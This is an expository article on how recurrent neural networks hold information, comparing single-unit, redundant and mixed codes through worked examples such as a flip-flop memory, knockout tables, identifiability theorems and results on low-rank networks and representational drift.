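# Single-unit and distributed representations in recurrent neural networks, and how context changes what a neural state means

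## How a recurrent network holds information in its units

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with a loop in its connections, so the activity of its units at each time step depends partly on their activity at the previous step. A unit is one artificial neuron, and its activity at each step is a single number. The loop carries information forward, so a word early in a sentence can still affect the output many words later. Engineers have used these networks for speech and translation, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. People in both fields want to find out what information a trained network is holding. A remembered item may be held in one unit or only in a pattern across many units. The same activity can also stand for different things when the task, the input or the connections change.

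### The update and the readout

At each time step t the network receives a list of input numbers, x_t, and computes a new list of activities, h_t, from that input and from its own previous activities:

h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

The list h_t is the hidden state. With 64 units it has 64 entries, and it is often convenient to treat it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. W is a table of recurrent weights, whose entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's last activity pushes unit i up or down. U does the same job for the inputs, and b is a constant push on each unit. The function f acts on every unit separately. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. A second equation produces the output:

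y_t = V h_t

V holds the readout weights, so each output is a weighted sum of the units' activities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the same update with W and U swapped.

A network in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) has three inputs, 64 tanh units and three outputs, which gives it 4,096 recurrent weights and 192 weights each in U and V. After training, these weights stay fixed and only the hidden state h changes while the network runs, so any information the network keeps from earlier inputs must be in h.

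Neuroscientists often prefer a version in continuous time, where the activities move gradually towards f(...) instead of jumping there. Jarne (2021), in *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks*, derives the discrete form from the continuous one. If time is divided into steps of size d and the unit's time constant is 1, each new activity is (1 − d) times the old one plus d times f(...). Setting d = 1 gives the update above.

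Without the recurrent weights W, the hidden state is h_t = f(U x_t + b). If a pulse of +1 or −1 arrives at step 3 and the input is zero from then on, the hidden state at step 4 is f(b) in either case, so no readout can recover which pulse arrived. One alternative to recurrence is to give the network a window of the last ten inputs at each step. The hidden state can then depend on the pulse for ten steps instead of one.

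Elman (1990) raised further objections to windows in *Finding Structure in Time*. The input has to be buffered, the longest pattern sets the size of the input layer, and a pattern that arrives two steps late looks like a different pattern (011100000 and 000111000 share a 1 in only one position). Elman's alternative copied the hidden activities into a set of extra units at each step and fed them back at the next. In one test, a network with two hidden units had to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000 bits, where every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error dropped at every third bit, where prediction is possible, and stayed high elsewhere. To predict those bits, the network had to hold one bit for one step. One hidden unit was highly active when the recent inputs were all alike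 and the other when they alternated, so neither simply stored the previous bit.

### Fixed points and attractors

If the recurrent weights in a loop are weak, the trace of a pulse shrinks at every step until nothing is left. To hold information indefinitely, the network needs fixed points, which are hidden states that each update leaves unchanged while the input x stays constant, so that h = f(W h + U x + b).

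A ball on ground with two valleys and a ridge between them can rest at the bottom of either valley, and it rolls back after a small nudge. A fixed point with this property is an attractor. The top of the ridge is also a fixed point, since a perfectly balanced ball would stay there, but the slightest push sends it down one side. Which valley the ball is in represents one bit. Small disturbances leave the bit unchanged, but a hard shove over the ridge flips it. If a valley has a level floor, the ball can rest anywhere along it, and that connected set of resting places can store a continuous quantity such as a position.

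Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, give a small example with two numbers, x1 and x2. The first changes at the rate (1 − x1²)x2 and the second at the rate x1/2 − x2. Both rates are zero at three points. Two of them, (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), are attractors. The third, (0, 0), is a saddle, which nearby states approach along one direction and leave along another. At either attractor, the sign of x1 or x2 alone gives the bit.

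The picture of valleys is a little too simple, because a network with arbitrary weights need not have a fixed landscape of heights, and any landscape it does have changes with the input. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, trained a network to remember two bits and found four attractors, one per combination. When they applied an input to the first channel, two of the four disappeared. A pulse can write a bit this way, because a state at an attractor that disappears has to move to one that remains. Fixed points therefore depend on the input as well as the network. Researchers also use "fixed" loosely. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, include states that drift very slowly on the time scale of the task.

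### What gates do to a unit

A plain unit overwrites its activity at every step. If a value is to survive, the weights have to rebuild it each time. Gated networks give each unit a way to keep its old value directly. The two common designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced as a simpler relative. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the GRU update for a single unit as a blend:

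h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t-1) + z_t g_t

Here g_t is a candidate value, which the unit computes much as a plain tanh unit would, and z_t is the update gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the whole previous hidden state. Suppose the unit's activity is 0.9 and the candidate is −0.4. The new activity is −0.4 if z is 1, but 0.887, almost unchanged, if z is 0.01. Small changes accumulate over many steps. After 100 steps, only about 37% of the original value is left at z = 0.01, compared with about 90% at z = 0.001. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the previous hidden state enters the candidate. The convention for z differs between papers, and Cho and colleagues define it the other way round, so that a value near 1 keeps the old activity.

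The GRU's blend has the same form as the continuous-time rule cut into steps, with z in place of d. But d is one constant for the whole network, while each GRU unit has its own z, which can change at each time step. Cho and colleagues therefore expected different units to learn different time scales.

An LSTM unit has a separate memory cell, c. A forget gate scales the cell's old content, an input gate scales what comes in, and the unit's visible activity is h = o × tanh(c), where o is an output gate. When o is near 0, the cell can hold a value that hardly appears in h, so a search for a memory in an LSTM has to cover the cells as well as the activities.

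Gates can greatly improve a recurrent network's performance. On raw speech recordings in sequences of length 8,000, Chung and colleagues measured a test error (negative log-probability, lower is better) of 7.62 for tanh units, 1.26 for LSTM units and 0.88 for GRU units, in networks with similar numbers of parameters. Gates also affect where a network can store information, because they work unit by unit. One GRU unit can keep a number for a long time without its neighbours' activities helping to rebuild it, although those neighbours still help to set its gate. This makes storage in a single unit easy to build, but training won't necessarily produce it.

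### Single-unit, distributed, redundant and mixed codes

A latent variable is a quantity, such as a remembered bit, that the network computes with and that an observer can recover from the hidden state using a formula. Dinc and colleagues use the simplest kind of formula, a weighted sum of the units' activities. A variable's code is the way it relates to the units.

In a single-unit code one unit carries the variable, and nobody needs the others to read it. In a distributed code a pattern across many units carries it. Two kinds of distributed code differ enough to need their own names. A redundant code gives each unit the whole variable, so that the network contains many copies. In a mixed code each unit depends on several variables, and one unit alone is ambiguous. Small cases with two bits, a and b, each +1 or −1, show the difference:

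| Code | Activities | How to read a |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit | h1 = a, h2 = b | h1 |
| Redundant | h1 = h2 = h3 = a, and h4 = h5 = h6 = b | any one of h1, h2, h3 |
| Mixed | h1 = (a + b)/2, h2 = (a − b)/2 | h1 + h2 |

In the mixed case, h1 is 1 when both bits are +1, −1 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. An observer who sees only that 0 cannot tell which bit is +1 and which is −1. The second unit's activity distinguishes these two combinations, so the network still holds both bits, and a readout that adds the two activities recovers a exactly.

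In the classic account of distributed representation, *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted it with a "local" scheme that gives every entity its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They argued for it partly on grounds of efficiency. If each unit responds to any feature within a zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the accuracy with which the whole group locates a single feature is proportional to the number of units times r to the power k − 1. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the group 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less precise. The advantage disappears when many features are close together, because each zone then contains several of them at once.

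A small network learned to link 20 letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, and it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words and did not eliminate any particular word. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

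The opposing idea is the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one specific, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea's history. The name comes from a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them all from the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, who can then conceive of mothers in general but not of his own. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. According to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the discovery of human neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston later revived the debate.

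The distinction between single-unit and distributed representations involves two separate counts, how many units carry each item and how many items each unit carries, so a code can fall between the two. Lettvin's 18,000 cells all carry the same single item, which makes them a redundant code. Gross points out that with so many copies, losing a cell or two might have no effect, so surviving the loss of one unit doesn't rule out grandmother cells. The 1986 definition requires many units per item and many items per unit, which is close to a mixed code. Hinton and colleagues conceded that the distinction can also blur because activating a local unit may spread activity to units for related concepts until many are active.

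### The flip-flop task

The n-bit flip-flop task, named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit, helps show which code a network uses because it specifies exactly what the network has to store. The network has n input channels and n outputs. Each channel is zero most of the time and occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must stay at the value of the last pulse on its own channel, regardless of pulses on the other channels. If a channel receives 0, +1, 0, 0, −1, 0, its output from the second step on should be +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. If the output is already +1, another +1 pulse should not change it.

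The 2026 paper *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* describes the one-bit version as a bistable memory, which needs two stable fixed points with a boundary between them.

 In *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* the delays between pulses vary at random, so the network cannot get by on timing alone.

Three bits give 2³ = 8 combinations to remember. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran three channels for 100 steps with a 5% chance of a flip at each step, so a bit typically had to last about 20 steps. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* also uses 100 steps but sets the chance at 30%, so a bit typically has to last only about three. Network sizes also vary, from 64 units in that paper to 1,000 in Sussillo and Barak's work.

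Between pulses, every input channel is at zero whichever of the eight combinations the network is supposed to be holding, so the difference has to be in the hidden state. Training penalises only wrong outputs, which leaves open how the network arranges eight states in a space of 64 or 1,000 dimensions.

One question is whether the network stores the bit in one unit, in copies across many units, or in a pattern that cannot be read from any single unit. Another is what a given activity means. If unit 17 has an activity of 0.8, that might indicate a +1 on the second channel, or it might do so only while the first bit is −1 or only while no pulse is arriving. The meaning can depend on context, which here means the rest of the hidden state, the current input and the weights through which the activity takes effect.

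## One bit in one unit and the same bit in a hundred

One tanh unit with a strong enough connection to itself can remember a bit. Its whole update is

h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + u_t)

where u_t is the input, 2 is the weight of the self-connection, and the output is simply h. While the input is zero, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h). Zero is one of them, but it is unstable. For small numbers tanh(x) almost equals x, so each step roughly doubles any small departure from zero. A unit that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and passes 0.95 at the ninth step. Growth stops because tanh flattens out, and the unit settles at about +0.96. A start at −0.01 leads to −0.96 in the same way. Near either value, each step removes about five-sixths of any small error. These are the two valleys, and zero is the ridge between them.

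An input pulse can set the bit. If the unit is at +0.96 and an input of −4 arrives for one step, the sum inside the tanh is about −2.1, so the activity becomes −0.97 and then settles at −0.96. If the unit is already at −0.96, the same pulse pushes it almost to −1 for one step and leaves the bit unchanged, as the flip-flop task requires. A pulse of −1 is too weak to flip the bit from +0.96. The activity drops to 0.72 and then climbs back. The pulse has to outweigh the self-connection, which contributes 2 × 0.96 = 1.92, so the ±1 pulses of the flip-flop task work if the input weight is 4.

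### A hundred units with the same behaviour

Now take 100 units and give each unit i a sign m_i, either +1 or −1, in any arrangement. With m for the list of signs, the update is

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + m u_t), where W = (2/100) m mᵀ

The product m mᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is m_i m_j. Every recurrent weight is therefore 0.02 between units with the same sign and −0.02 between units with opposite signs. The output is a weighted sum of all the activities:

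k = m·h/100 = (m_1 h_1 + ... + m_100 h_100)/100

This network has 10,000 recurrent weights instead of one, but k obeys the one-unit equation exactly. Unit i receives (2/100) m_i (m_1 h_1 + ... + m_100 h_100) from the others and itself, which is 2m_i k_(t-1). Its next activity is tanh(2m_i k_(t-1) + m_i u_t). Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the sign comes outside:

h_(i,t) = m_i tanh(2k_(t-1) + u_t)

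To get the new k, multiply each activity by its own m_i and average. Since m_i² = 1, all hundred terms are equal, and

k_t = tanh(2k_(t-1) + u_t)

If both networks start at zero and receive the same inputs, their outputs match exactly at every step, so no experiment that uses only inputs and outputs can show which network has one unit.

From the first update onwards, h_i = m_i k, so every unit holds the whole variable, up to a known sign. This redundancy can be quantified with mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If the stored value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, it has one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin flip. Each of the hundred units carries that full bit, so all hundred together carry no more information than one. If independent noise disturbs each unit, however, averaging all hundred after correcting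 for their signs cuts the noise by a factor of ten. The correction is needed because, if half the signs are negative, the plain average of the noiseless activities is zero whichever bit the network holds.

Raising one positive unit by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves k unchanged. This is a readout-null direction, a direction in which the hidden state can move without changing the output. The network has 99 independent directions of this kind. A disturbance along any of them disappears at the next update because the recurrent weights pass on only k.

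### What a knockout shows

A knockout forces chosen units to a constant value, usually zero. Knocking out the only unit of the one-unit memory destroys it. In the hundred-unit memory, suppose that a fraction f of the units survives. Each survivor still follows h_i = m_i tanh(2k + u), but k now adds up only 100f equal terms and still divides by 100:

k_t = f tanh(2k_(t-1) + u_t)

When k is near zero and there is no input, each step multiplies k by about 2f. If f is above one half, small departures from zero grow and the network keeps two stable states. If f is one half or less, k decays to zero from any starting value and the bit is lost.

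| Surviving units | Stable values of k | Pulse needed to flip the bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.96 | 1.92 |
| 99 | ±0.95 | 1.89 |
| 75 | ±0.64 | 1.29 |
| 60 | ±0.40 | 0.79 |
| 51 | ±0.12 | 0.25 |
| 50 or fewer | 0 only | no bit to flip |

The memory survives the loss of 49 units, but it gets easier to erase long before it fails. A test that only checks the sign of the output would not detect this weakening.

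The limit of one half comes from the weight of 2, not the number of units. With a weight of g instead, the network stays bistable as long as f exceeds 1/g. If g = 4, it can lose almost three quarters of its units. If g = 1.005, losing any one of the hundred units destroys the memory, even though all hundred carried the bit. A memory that fails after one unit is knocked out may therefore still have a redundant code.

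The value at which units are held also matters. If the experimenter holds some units at m_i, the pattern for a stored +1, instead of at zero, they push k upwards at every step. Holding 16 units this way is enough to eliminate the negative state.

### Two codes that mix two bits

A code that stores two bits can mix them as well as copy them. Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The mixed code in the earlier table used two units with activities s = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2. Half the time s is nonzero and determines a, and otherwise s is 0 and leaves a unknown, so s carries half a bit about a on average. So does d, and each unit also carries half a bit about b. Exactly one of the two units is nonzero at any moment, so together they carry the full bit about a and the full bit about b. As before, s + d gives a, and s − d gives b.

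A code that is harder to read sets p = a and q = ab, so q is +1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. Knowing only p or only q leaves b equally likely to be +1 or −1, so neither unit alone carries any information about b. Together they determine b, because b = pq. When p is +1, q equals b, and when p is −1, q is the opposite of b, so the meaning of q reverses with the state of p.

| Units observed | Bits about a | Bits about b |
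|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s and d | 1 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 |

No linear readout can recover b from p and q. Such a readout would take the sign of w_1 p + w_2 q + c. This sum would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its values at those points add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The sum would also have to be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where its values again add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative, which is a contradiction. An observer who tries only linear decoders would conclude that the network no longer stores b.

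This code and the plain one, with a in one unit and b in the other, use the same four hidden states, (±1, ±1), and differ only in the labels on two of them. Two units that each have a self-connection of 2 could hold either code equally well. Writing to this code is harder, though, because a +1 pulse on b's channel has to push q up when p is +1 and down when p is −1, while a fixed input weight pushes q the same way every time. A pulse that changes a also has to flip q so that b stays the same. A plain tanh network needs extra units to compute these products.

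The zeros in the table also depend on the statistics of the bits. If a is +1 nine times in ten, then q matches b nine times in ten and carries about 0.53 bits of information on b. An observer with such data might call q "the b unit" and would misread b whenever a was −1.

### Which changes of code preserve behaviour

Going from a and b to s and d is a linear change of coordinates. In a network without the tanh, we can make any invertible change of this kind without affecting the outputs. If T is an invertible matrix, we can replace each hidden state h by Th, the recurrent weights W by TWT⁻¹, the input weights U by TU and the readout V by VT⁻¹. Each T cancels with a T⁻¹, so the outputs stay the same. Every linear network with one unit for a and another for b therefore has an equivalent with one unit for s and another for d. However, a linear network is a poor memory for bits. If it leaves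 the states for +1 and −1 unchanged, it also leaves every state between them unchanged, so it can't correct a state that has drifted from one toward the other.

The tanh that creates the valleys also restricts T, because the same substitution works only if tanh(Tx) equals T tanh(x) for every x. A T that mixes units fails this condition. For example, the average of 4 and 0 is 2, and tanh(2) is 0.96, but the average of tanh(4) and tanh(0) is only 0.50. More generally, suppose one row of T has two nonzero entries. Differentiating the condition with respect to each of the two matching inputs shows that the slope of tanh would have to be the same at both inputs, whatever their values, but the slope varies with the input. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry t, and tanh(tx) = t tanh(x) holds for every x only if t is +1 or −1. Such a T can only reorder the units and flip their signs.

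Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved that for nearly all continuous-time tanh networks, no quite different tanh network behaves the same. Their one-unit example illustrates the idea. If c tanh(bu) = c′ tanh(b′u) for every input u, then the first derivatives at zero give cb = c′b′, and the third derivatives give cb³ = c′b′³. Unless these products are zero, b² = b′², so the weights match up to sign. If the unit were linear, equal outputs would fix only the product cb.

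A companion result covers networks that update in steps, like the ones here. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, assume no constant pushes b, a hidden state that starts at zero, and an activation function that is smooth, odd and flat at the extremes, with a nonzero slope at zero and infinitely many nonzero derivatives there. Tanh qualifies. They also need three things of the weights:

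- Every unit receives some input directly, and no two units have the same input weights, even after a change of sign.
- Every unit has a nonzero weight to at least one output.
- If straight lines replace the tanh functions, the inputs can drive the hidden state in every direction, a property called controllability.

Two networks that meet these conditions produce the same outputs for every input sequence only if they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. A network of n units has 2ⁿ × n! such rearrangements. Because this number is finite, no continuous path of equivalent networks connects the rearranged networks. The conditions differ slightly in continuous time, where Albertini and Sontag require every input weight to be nonzero and the network to be both controllable and observable. Observable means that different hidden states eventually produce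 different outputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) found in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* that symmetries of the activation function also relate feed-forward networks that compute the same function.

The one-unit memory satisfies the discrete-time conditions, so the only other equivalent version is the one with negative input and output weights. Two such units side by side, one for a and one for b, have eight equivalent versions, none of which uses s and d. To use s and d, the hidden state would have to rest at both (c, 0) and (0, c). Resting at (c, 0) requires a zero weight from unit 1 to unit 2, and resting at (0, c) requires a zero weight from unit 2 to unit 1. Each unit then needs a self-connection above 1 to hold its nonzero value, but this makes zero unstable, so neither state can last.

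The theorem implies that the units cannot be rotated freely, but not that each unit represents one meaningful variable. If a minimal network has a mixed code, any other minimal network with the same outputs has the same mixed code. The theorem applies only to networks with identical outputs for all inputs. Two networks trained on the flip-flop task agree only roughly, and only on the kind of pulses used in training, so the theorem does not imply that their hidden states match.

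### Why spare units restore the freedom

The hundred-unit memory behaves exactly like the one-unit memory despite having a different number of units. This is consistent with the theorem because the hundred-unit memory doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. All its input weights are +1 or −1, so any two units have the same input weight apart from sign, and its inputs can drive the hidden state in only one of 100 directions.

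Networks with this kind of surplus also have continuous freedom in their weights. Keep the signs m, but let the network sum its activities with a different list of weights n:

W = (2/100) m nᵀ, with k = n·h/100

The earlier derivation holds as long as the average of n_i m_i is 1. This is one condition on the hundred entries of n, so 99 of them remain free. At one extreme, n = m, as in the case above. At the other, n_1 = 100m_1 and all other entries of n are zero. Given the same inputs from a zero start, these two networks have identical activity in every unit at every step, so even a perfect recording of all hundred units could not distinguish them, but knocking out units can. In the second network, losing unit 1 destroys the memory at once, while losing the other 99 has no effect on it because they follow the bit without helping to store it.

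Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, describe how to find such followers from the weights. Their procedure lists the units that feed the output directly, adds the units that feed those, and continues until the list stops growing. Any unit not on the list can be removed. In the lopsided network, this leaves only unit 1, with a self-connection of 2, which is the one-unit memory again. They also proved that observability is necessary, because without it the same network started from two different hidden states can give the same outputs. The network whose output is a sum is far from observable, because the sum ignores 99 directions of the hidden state.

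### Low-rank networks and their latent variables

The weights m nᵀ have rank one, so everything the units pass to each other goes through a single number, k. Weights of rank K pass K numbers. Dinc and colleagues built a general account of neural codes on such networks. They write the recurrent weights of N units as a sum of K terms, each of the form m nᵀ/N, and each latent variable as the weighted sum κ = n·h/N. The "encoding" weights n set how much each unit contributes to the latent variable. The "embedding" weights m set how strongly the latent variable drives each unit, and so what an experimenter would see that unit respond to. Like k, the latent variables follow their own equation, in which individual units do not appear. With enough units, that equation can approximate any smooth dynamics in K dimensions. A larger network can therefore hold, at least approximately, the rotated codes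 that two tanh units could not.

Their two-bit network with four attractors is of this kind. They trained a 100-unit network on the task, then fitted a rank-2 network to its activity. The low rank was therefore partly their choice, though they report that low-rank approximations often work for networks trained on tasks. In the rank-2 network, only a few units responded strongly to the stored bits, and each of these responded strongly to just one bit.

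The weights alone do not determine which two latent variables to use. If κ_1 and κ_2 describe the network, any invertible linear mixture of them describes it equally well, with matching changes to m and n. Dinc and colleagues regressed the network's outputs on the latent variables and chose the mixture that lined up with the two bits. Mixing latent variables changes only the description and leaves every weight and activity the same, unlike the symmetries that Albertini and Sontag studied, which change the network by reordering units or flipping signs. So a and b describe the network as well as s and d do. The product ab is not a linear mixture of a and b, and a network needs one more latent variable to make it available to a linear readout.

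Some researchers add an assumption to narrow the choice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, penalise statistical dependence between groups of latent variables. This gave more interpretable results on simulated data and on recordings from monkeys and mice. The penalty is sensible when the underlying variables are independent, but it would not help with p and q, because if a and b are independent fair bits, then a and ab are independent too.

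Separating m from n also explains why a unit's responses can be a poor guide to its role. Dinc and colleagues added 100 units to their two-bit network and gave them embedding weights but no encoding weights. About 20 of the new units responded to the stored bits. The researchers also added random connections among all 200 units, roughly twice as strong as the structured ones, to make the units' roles harder to infer from the wiring. Disturbing the original units changed the stored state, but when the new units were disturbed, the network soon returned to the memory it had held before. Small networks trained only on the three-bit task, however, contained few or no units that responded to the bits without helping to store them. In these networks, the encoding, embedding and input weights were strongly correlated across units (coefficients of 0.87 to 0.97).

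One variable can also occupy many dimensions of activity. Suppose each unit is silent until the variable κ passes a threshold, after which its activity rises linearly with κ, and every unit has a different threshold. As κ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden state traces a curve that bends at each threshold, and with N units the curve spans all N dimensions. Counting the dimensions of recorded activity therefore doesn't give the number of variables it represents.

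### Slow memories and drifting units

Neurons react within milliseconds, but decisions can take seconds. Dinc and colleagues gave their units a time constant of about one millisecond and drew the weights at random. A thousand units could then support a latent variable that operated about as fast as the units themselves, but a latent variable that operated over seconds required about a million units.

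The one-unit memory holds its bit forever, so this cannot be a general requirement for memory. It comes from combining slow movement with random weights. In continuous time, the latent variable decays towards zero while the recurrent input pushes it away. It moves slowly only if the two nearly cancel. Near zero, the balance depends on the average of n_i m_i, which has to be just above 1 for a slow memory with two stable states. The variances and correlation that Dinc and colleagues chose for their slowest case put that average at about 1.01. In a random sample of a thousand units, the average varies by about 0.06, so it often falls below 1 and the memory is lost. In a sample of a million it varies by less than 0.002, so using many units can make up for imprecise weights. A designer who could set the weights exactly would need far fewer units. A single one-millisecond unit with a self-connection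 of 0.999 takes about a second to lose its value, but an error of 0.001 in that weight would ruin the memory.

The same averaging also matters for representational drift, the gradual change neuroscientists observe in what individual neurons respond to. Dinc and colleagues simulated drift by changing the embedding weights m while keeping the encoding weights n fixed. If each m_i shifts by a small amount Δ_i, the effect on the latent variable depends, to a first approximation, on the average of n_i Δ_i, weighted by how sensitive each unit is at the time. When the weighted products cancel, the latent variable evolves much as before, even though individual units respond differently.

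The simulations were consistent with this. Networks of a few hundred units kept their memories when drift was confined to directions that cancel. Completely random drift cancels only on average, and networks needed a few thousand units to withstand it. When the drift aligned with the encoding weights, even 300,000 units were not enough. In the 100-unit network for two bits, a strong cancelling drift (a standard deviation of 0.8, where the largest embedding weights were around 1) moved the four attractors closer to zero without eliminating any, whereas an aligned drift of only 0.1 eliminated them all. A milder drift made some units that had responded to one bit respond to both, while the network still stored the same two bits.

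This result depends largely on keeping n fixed, because a readout set up before the drift then still adds the units in the right proportions afterwards. Dinc and colleagues leave open whether drift in real brains preserves those proportions or happens to avoid the directions that matter.

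## When theory predicts one variable per unit

A network with spare units can produce the same behaviour with many codes, so behaviour alone does not favour keeping one variable per unit. That arrangement has an advantage when activity is penalised and cannot fall below zero. Biological neurons meet both conditions, because each spike uses energy and a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Many artificial networks come close to meeting them, because their units often apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their training often penalises large weights.

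### Why it matters that activity cannot be negative

Two independent bits a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, can be encoded with one unit per bit or with one unit for their sum and another for their difference. If energy is the average sum of squared activities, the first code uses 1 + 1 = 2. The second, rescaled to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, also uses 2, because this transformation of (a, b) preserves length. Minimising energy alone therefore doesn't favour either code.

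If activities cannot be negative, each unit needs a constant bias that raises its lowest value to zero. A unit for one bit needs a bias of 1. A unit for (a + b)/√2 needs a bias of √2, because a and b are sometimes both −1. Each bias adds its square to the energy, so the separate code now uses 4 and the mixed code uses 6.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version for independent variables that all have variance σ² and range from −r to r. Let M_jk be the weight of variable k in unit j, and let C be the total variance of the units. With the smallest possible biases, the energy is

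(1 + r²/σ²) C + r² Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

where the sum runs over all units j and all ordered pairs of different variables k and l. For a given C, only the second term depends on the code, and it is zero only if no unit has weights on two variables. The result limits the number of variables per unit but not the number of units per variable. Four copies of a unit at half the activity, each with half the readout weight, cost the same as the original, so a redundant code can also be optimal.

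### The range condition

Variables in real tasks are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, dropped that assumption and found that the combinations of extreme values matter most. Their model is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes variables s as activities z and then reads them back:

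z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

The readout has to be perfect. Among all codes that satisfy these equations, the optimal one minimises the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose s1 and s2 can each be −1, 0 or 1, and all nine combinations are equally common. The sum-and-difference code needs a large bias because of the corner combinations, such as (−1, −1). If the four corners never occur, s1 + s2 never falls below −1, and the bias can be half as large. The weights cost the same in both codes, so only the activity matters:

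| Combinations that occur | Energy, one variable per unit | Energy, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| The five without corners | 2.80 | 1.80 |

Removing only (−1, −1) is enough to make some mixing worthwhile. A single unit for s1 + s2 then uses 2.5, while two units that carry the same amounts of s1 and s2 separately use 2.75. The optimal code therefore includes at least one mixed unit, although switching completely to sums and differences would use more than keeping the variables separate.

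The exact condition compares a mixed unit with the separate units that could replace it. Subtract each variable's mean, and choose its sign so that its minimum, m_1 or m_2, is no further from zero than its maximum. With two variables, the optimal code has at most one variable per unit if and only if, for all nonzero weights w_1 and w_2,

(min(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2))² + 2 w_1 w_2 ⟨s_1 s_2⟩ > w_1² m_1² + w_2² m_2²

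where ⟨ ⟩ means the average. The weight cost λ drops out because separating the variables also minimises the cost of the weights.

The condition also has a geometric form. If the variables are uncorrelated, they separate if a rubber band stretched around the data points encloses an ellipse that crosses the axes at ±m_1 and ±m_2. For the grid, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The band around all nine points is a square that encloses the circle, but removing the corner points leaves a diamond that cuts through the circle.

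So variables separate whenever all the corners occur, no matter how strongly the variables are correlated. For two bits that match 99% of the time, the penalty is still 4 with separate units and 6 with the mixed code. This result depends on perfect readout. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error and gave one corner of a square a probability of 0.01, the optimal code could ignore that corner and mix the variables.

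The flip-flop task produces every combination of its bits, so it satisfies the range condition. But tanh units can have negative activities, so the theorem does not predict that a tanh network will give each bit its own unit.

### Tests in recurrent networks

A linear recurrent network can sustain only sine waves and constants, so Dorrell and colleagues first trained linear networks of 16 units to produce two cosine waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the theory predicts separate units. If one frequency is twice the other, the fast wave is at +1 whenever the slow one is at −1, so they are never both at −1. A unit with activity cos(t) + 0.2 cos(2t) then needs a bias of 0.8 to stay nonnegative, and the square of that bias is 0.64. Separate units would need biases whose squares add up to 1.04.

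Frequencies in a ratio of 3 to 2 also miss the exact corner, but only narrowly. An equal mixture needs a bias of about 1.63, whose square is 2.67, compared with 2 for separate units. The trained networks followed this pattern, mixing frequencies when one was a whole multiple of the other and separating them otherwise. Dorrell and colleagues proved the irrational and whole-multiple cases, but they proved the result for other ratios only when the two waves are in phase. ReLU networks of 16 units showed the same pattern when they had to turn pulses at two frequencies into waves at the sum and difference frequencies.

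In a less artificial test, a ReLU network with 64 units learned to imitate a two-unit tanh network from 10,000 sequences. The researchers chose the inputs to control which combinations of activities the two tanh units had. When the two activities were correlated but the corners remained (the combinations in which both activities are extreme), the larger network still represented the activities mostly in separate units. Removing the corners mixed the two activities within units, and making the corners rarer mixed them more slowly.

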